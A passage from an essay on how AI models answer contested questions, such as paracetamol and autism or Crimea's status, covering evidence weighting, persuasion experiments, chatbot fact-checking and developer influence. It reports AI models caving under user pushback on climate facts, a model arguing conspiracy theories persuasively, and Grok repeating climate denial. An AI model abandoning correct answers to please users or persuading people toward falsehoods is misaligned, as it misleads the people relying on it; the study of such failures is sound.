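| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

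An AI model has to consider how the evidence divides as well as how much there is. With one unit of evidence it should say that little is known, and with eight units on one side it can answer plainly. If there are four units on each side, the formula gives the same low uncertainty as for eight on one side, but the model should describe the conflict. The formula also doesn't distinguish copies from independent evidence, so ten news sites repeating one warning could count as ten units.

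Hossain and colleagues list several causes of conflict between documents, including the passage of time, errors and real uncertainty. When documents differ because of their dates, the newer one is usually the better choice. But a model that always prefers the latest page would get the CDC's page on vaccines wrong, because the agency changed its wording without a new body of evidence.

The system in *ArbGraph* (2026) resolves contradictions before the model starts writing, because one wrong claim near the beginning can distort everything after it. *ConflictScore* (2026) includes a prompt telling the model to hedge and consider all perspectives if they exist. That instruction would suit the legal dispute over Crimea, but on paracetamol it might lead a model to give a president's remark the same weight as the sibling studies.

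### What these answers do to readers

In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in which 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Each then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their specific reasons with evidence. After three rounds, belief in the theory had fallen by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The researchers' 2025 follow-up suggests that the evidence caused the drop, because the effect largely disappeared when the model had to persuade people without facts.

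But in a 2026 follow-up by Costello and colleagues, a model that argued for conspiracy theories raised belief in them as effectively as one that argued against them lowered it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead, but probably can't eliminate it, since leaving out facts can mislead even when everything stated is true.

Ordinary mistakes are persuasive too. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports a study in which 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-5.1, and rated them again. The chatbots gave correct verdicts on roughly 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot version and headline type.

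| Headline and verdict | Average change in trust, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict from the chatbot lowered trust in a true headline about as much as a correct verdict raised it. People were somewhat more resistant when the chatbot wrongly endorsed a false headline. Even a verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines in both experiments, and in true ones in the first. A reader who is told only that a causal link "has not been established" may likewise end up more worried than the evidence justifies, so a model should also say how large an effect the studies could have missed.

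He and colleagues designed some chatbots to lean left and others right, and the lean made surprisingly little difference. People mostly accepted corrections from a chatbot on the other political side. But the experiment was on Americans, so it can't show whether a Russian would accept a correction about Crimea from an American company's model.

A less accurate model can undo the benefit. In a 2024 experiment led by DeVerna, fact-checks from an older version of ChatGPT, which had labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true, didn't reliably help people tell true headlines from false ones. None of these experiments compared answers that start with the evidence with answers that start with the authorities, so the advantage of starting with the evidence is still an assumption.

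### One mistake in every country

A drug regulator's mistake mostly affects its own country, but a model can repeat the same mistake to users in dozens of countries. Asking a second model may not help much. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study of 71 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance.

Deferring to authorities also spreads mistakes, as WHO's 2020 denial that COVID-19 was airborne showed. But with an evidence-first answer, outsiders can see which studies it rests on. A pharmacist in Nairobi who notices a misread study can point to the sentence, and one correction can then reach every country, but only if the developer listens. Fact-checkers publish correction notes, whereas people who got a wrong answer from a model usually don't learn that it has since changed.

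### Evidence that a state has shaped

Governments influence the text that models learn from, and they can withhold data, ban opinion polls or choose which research to fund. A model that starts from the available evidence may therefore be relying on what a government wanted it to find.

Primary evidence is usually harder to manipulate than commentary. Kennedy's department could rewrite the CDC's page, but it has no control over Sweden's birth records. On medical questions, researchers in several countries can check one another's results, and a model can give more weight to findings that have held up under those checks.

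The reply is much weaker for Crimea. Russia decides who may carry out surveys there, and calling publicly for the peninsula's return to Ukraine is a crime. A poll that finds overwhelming support for Russia could be accurate, but the model should tell the reader about the conditions in which people answered. Sometimes it should conclude that outsiders can't measure what Crimeans want.

### The company as judge

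If a model weighs the evidence itself, the company that trained it has great influence over what counts as good evidence. Few companies can afford to build such models, as He and colleagues point out, and users didn't elect any of them. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that the scientist Andrew Dessler found the third version of Grok promoting fringe views on climate that earlier versions had not. Climate research had not changed between versions in any way that would explain the difference. Grok attributed the change to xAI's attempt to make it politically neutral, though a model's account of its own training is poor evidence of what the company did.

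The other methods don't remove the developer's influence, because the developer still chooses the authority or the list of positions. Evidence-first answering does give the developer more room for error, because weighing studies involves many small judgements that nobody sees. But it also gives critics more to test. Dessler could say that Grok's arguments were wrong, whereas a verdict alone would have given him less to test.

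Developers could publish the rules they use for weighing evidence and have outside specialists test the answers, preferably in several countries. Using one company's model to test another's is a poor substitute, because models often share mistakes.

### Giving way under pressure

A model can weigh the evidence correctly and then abandon its conclusion because the user objects. Researchers at UNESCO and University College London tested this on 15 models. They challenged the models' correct answers, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model gave way at least sometimes, and some ended up endorsing the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

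Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure, according to Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*. The report's widely quoted figure of "eight in ten" means that, of the answers that eventually changed, about four in five did so after a single objection, according to EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026). It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that changed. Together, the two figures imply that one objection overturned roughly a quarter or more of the correct answers.

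Users should be able to change a model's mind, since they are sometimes right. But "I don't think so" has a likelihood ratio close to 1 in the earlier calculation, because people object to correct answers too. Claimed expertise deserves a little more weight, though a model can't check it. If the user cites a study, the model can look it up, and should change its answer only if the study exists and shows what the user says it does. Developers could train this behaviour by rewarding a model for changing its mind when, and only when, it gets a sound reason.

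Deferring to an authority probably wouldn't make a model's answers hold up better, even though an official position is easy to repeat. The models in this test abandoned a conclusion that the UN's climate panel and practically every national science academy accept. A model that gives up the evidence after one objection would probably give up an official position as well.

### Both claims, answered from the evidence

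For the claim that taking paracetamol in pregnancy causes autism, the procedure could produce this:

> The best evidence suggests that taking paracetamol during pregnancy doesn't cause autism. Some studies have found slightly more autism among children whose mothers took it. But in a Swedish study of nearly 2.5 million people, the difference disappeared when researchers compared siblings, which suggests that genes or family circumstances explain the link. A large effect is very unlikely, though no study can rule out a tiny one. A high fever can harm the baby, so the fear of autism isn't a good reason to leave one untreated. It's best to use the lowest dose that works for the shortest time, and to ask a doctor if the fever continues. The European and British regulators have found no evidence that the drug causes autism. The American regulator says that a causal link has not been established,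 but suggests considering less paracetamol for mild fevers. The research doesn't support the much stronger warning President Trump gave in September 2025.

For advice on doses, the model uses deference. The sibling studies don't establish how much a woman should take, so the model relies on drug regulators and doctors, and it should follow the local label on matters such as the maximum dose. The closing sentences, on who disagrees and about what, are pluralistic reporting. If the FDA announced, without new research, that paracetamol causes autism, the model would have to rewrite only those sentences. Similarly, when the CDC changed its page on vaccines, an answer with this structure would have needed changes only to its account of who disagrees.

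For the claim that Crimea is part of Russia, the evidence settles less:

> Russia has governed Crimea since its forces took control in 2014, so travellers there deal with Russian officials. Most international lawyers outside Russia think it isn't lawfully part of Russia, because the UN Charter forbids using force against another state's territory and Ukraine never agreed to give Crimea up. Russia argues that Crimeans chose to join it in a referendum, but the vote took place under Russian military occupation, the ballot offered no option to keep the existing status, and the official figures are doubtful. The Crimean Tatars' representative body called for a boycott. The UN General Assembly declared the referendum invalid by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. Both countries' constitutions list Crimea as their own territory.

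Much of this repeats the pluralistic answer in a different order, but the evidence-first method also explains why lawyers reject the annexation and why the referendum is weak support for Russia's argument. The model defers to specialists for the legal conclusion, and it should say so, as this answer does. A reader who thinks those lawyers are biased can at least examine the reasons.

The additions also make the answer harder to give in Russia, where saying plainly that the annexation was unlawful is legally riskier than listing each side's views. If someone asks whether Crimea ought to be Russian, more research into the events of 2014 won't answer the question. The model can correct factual errors in each side's case, but otherwise it has to go back to reporting the arguments.
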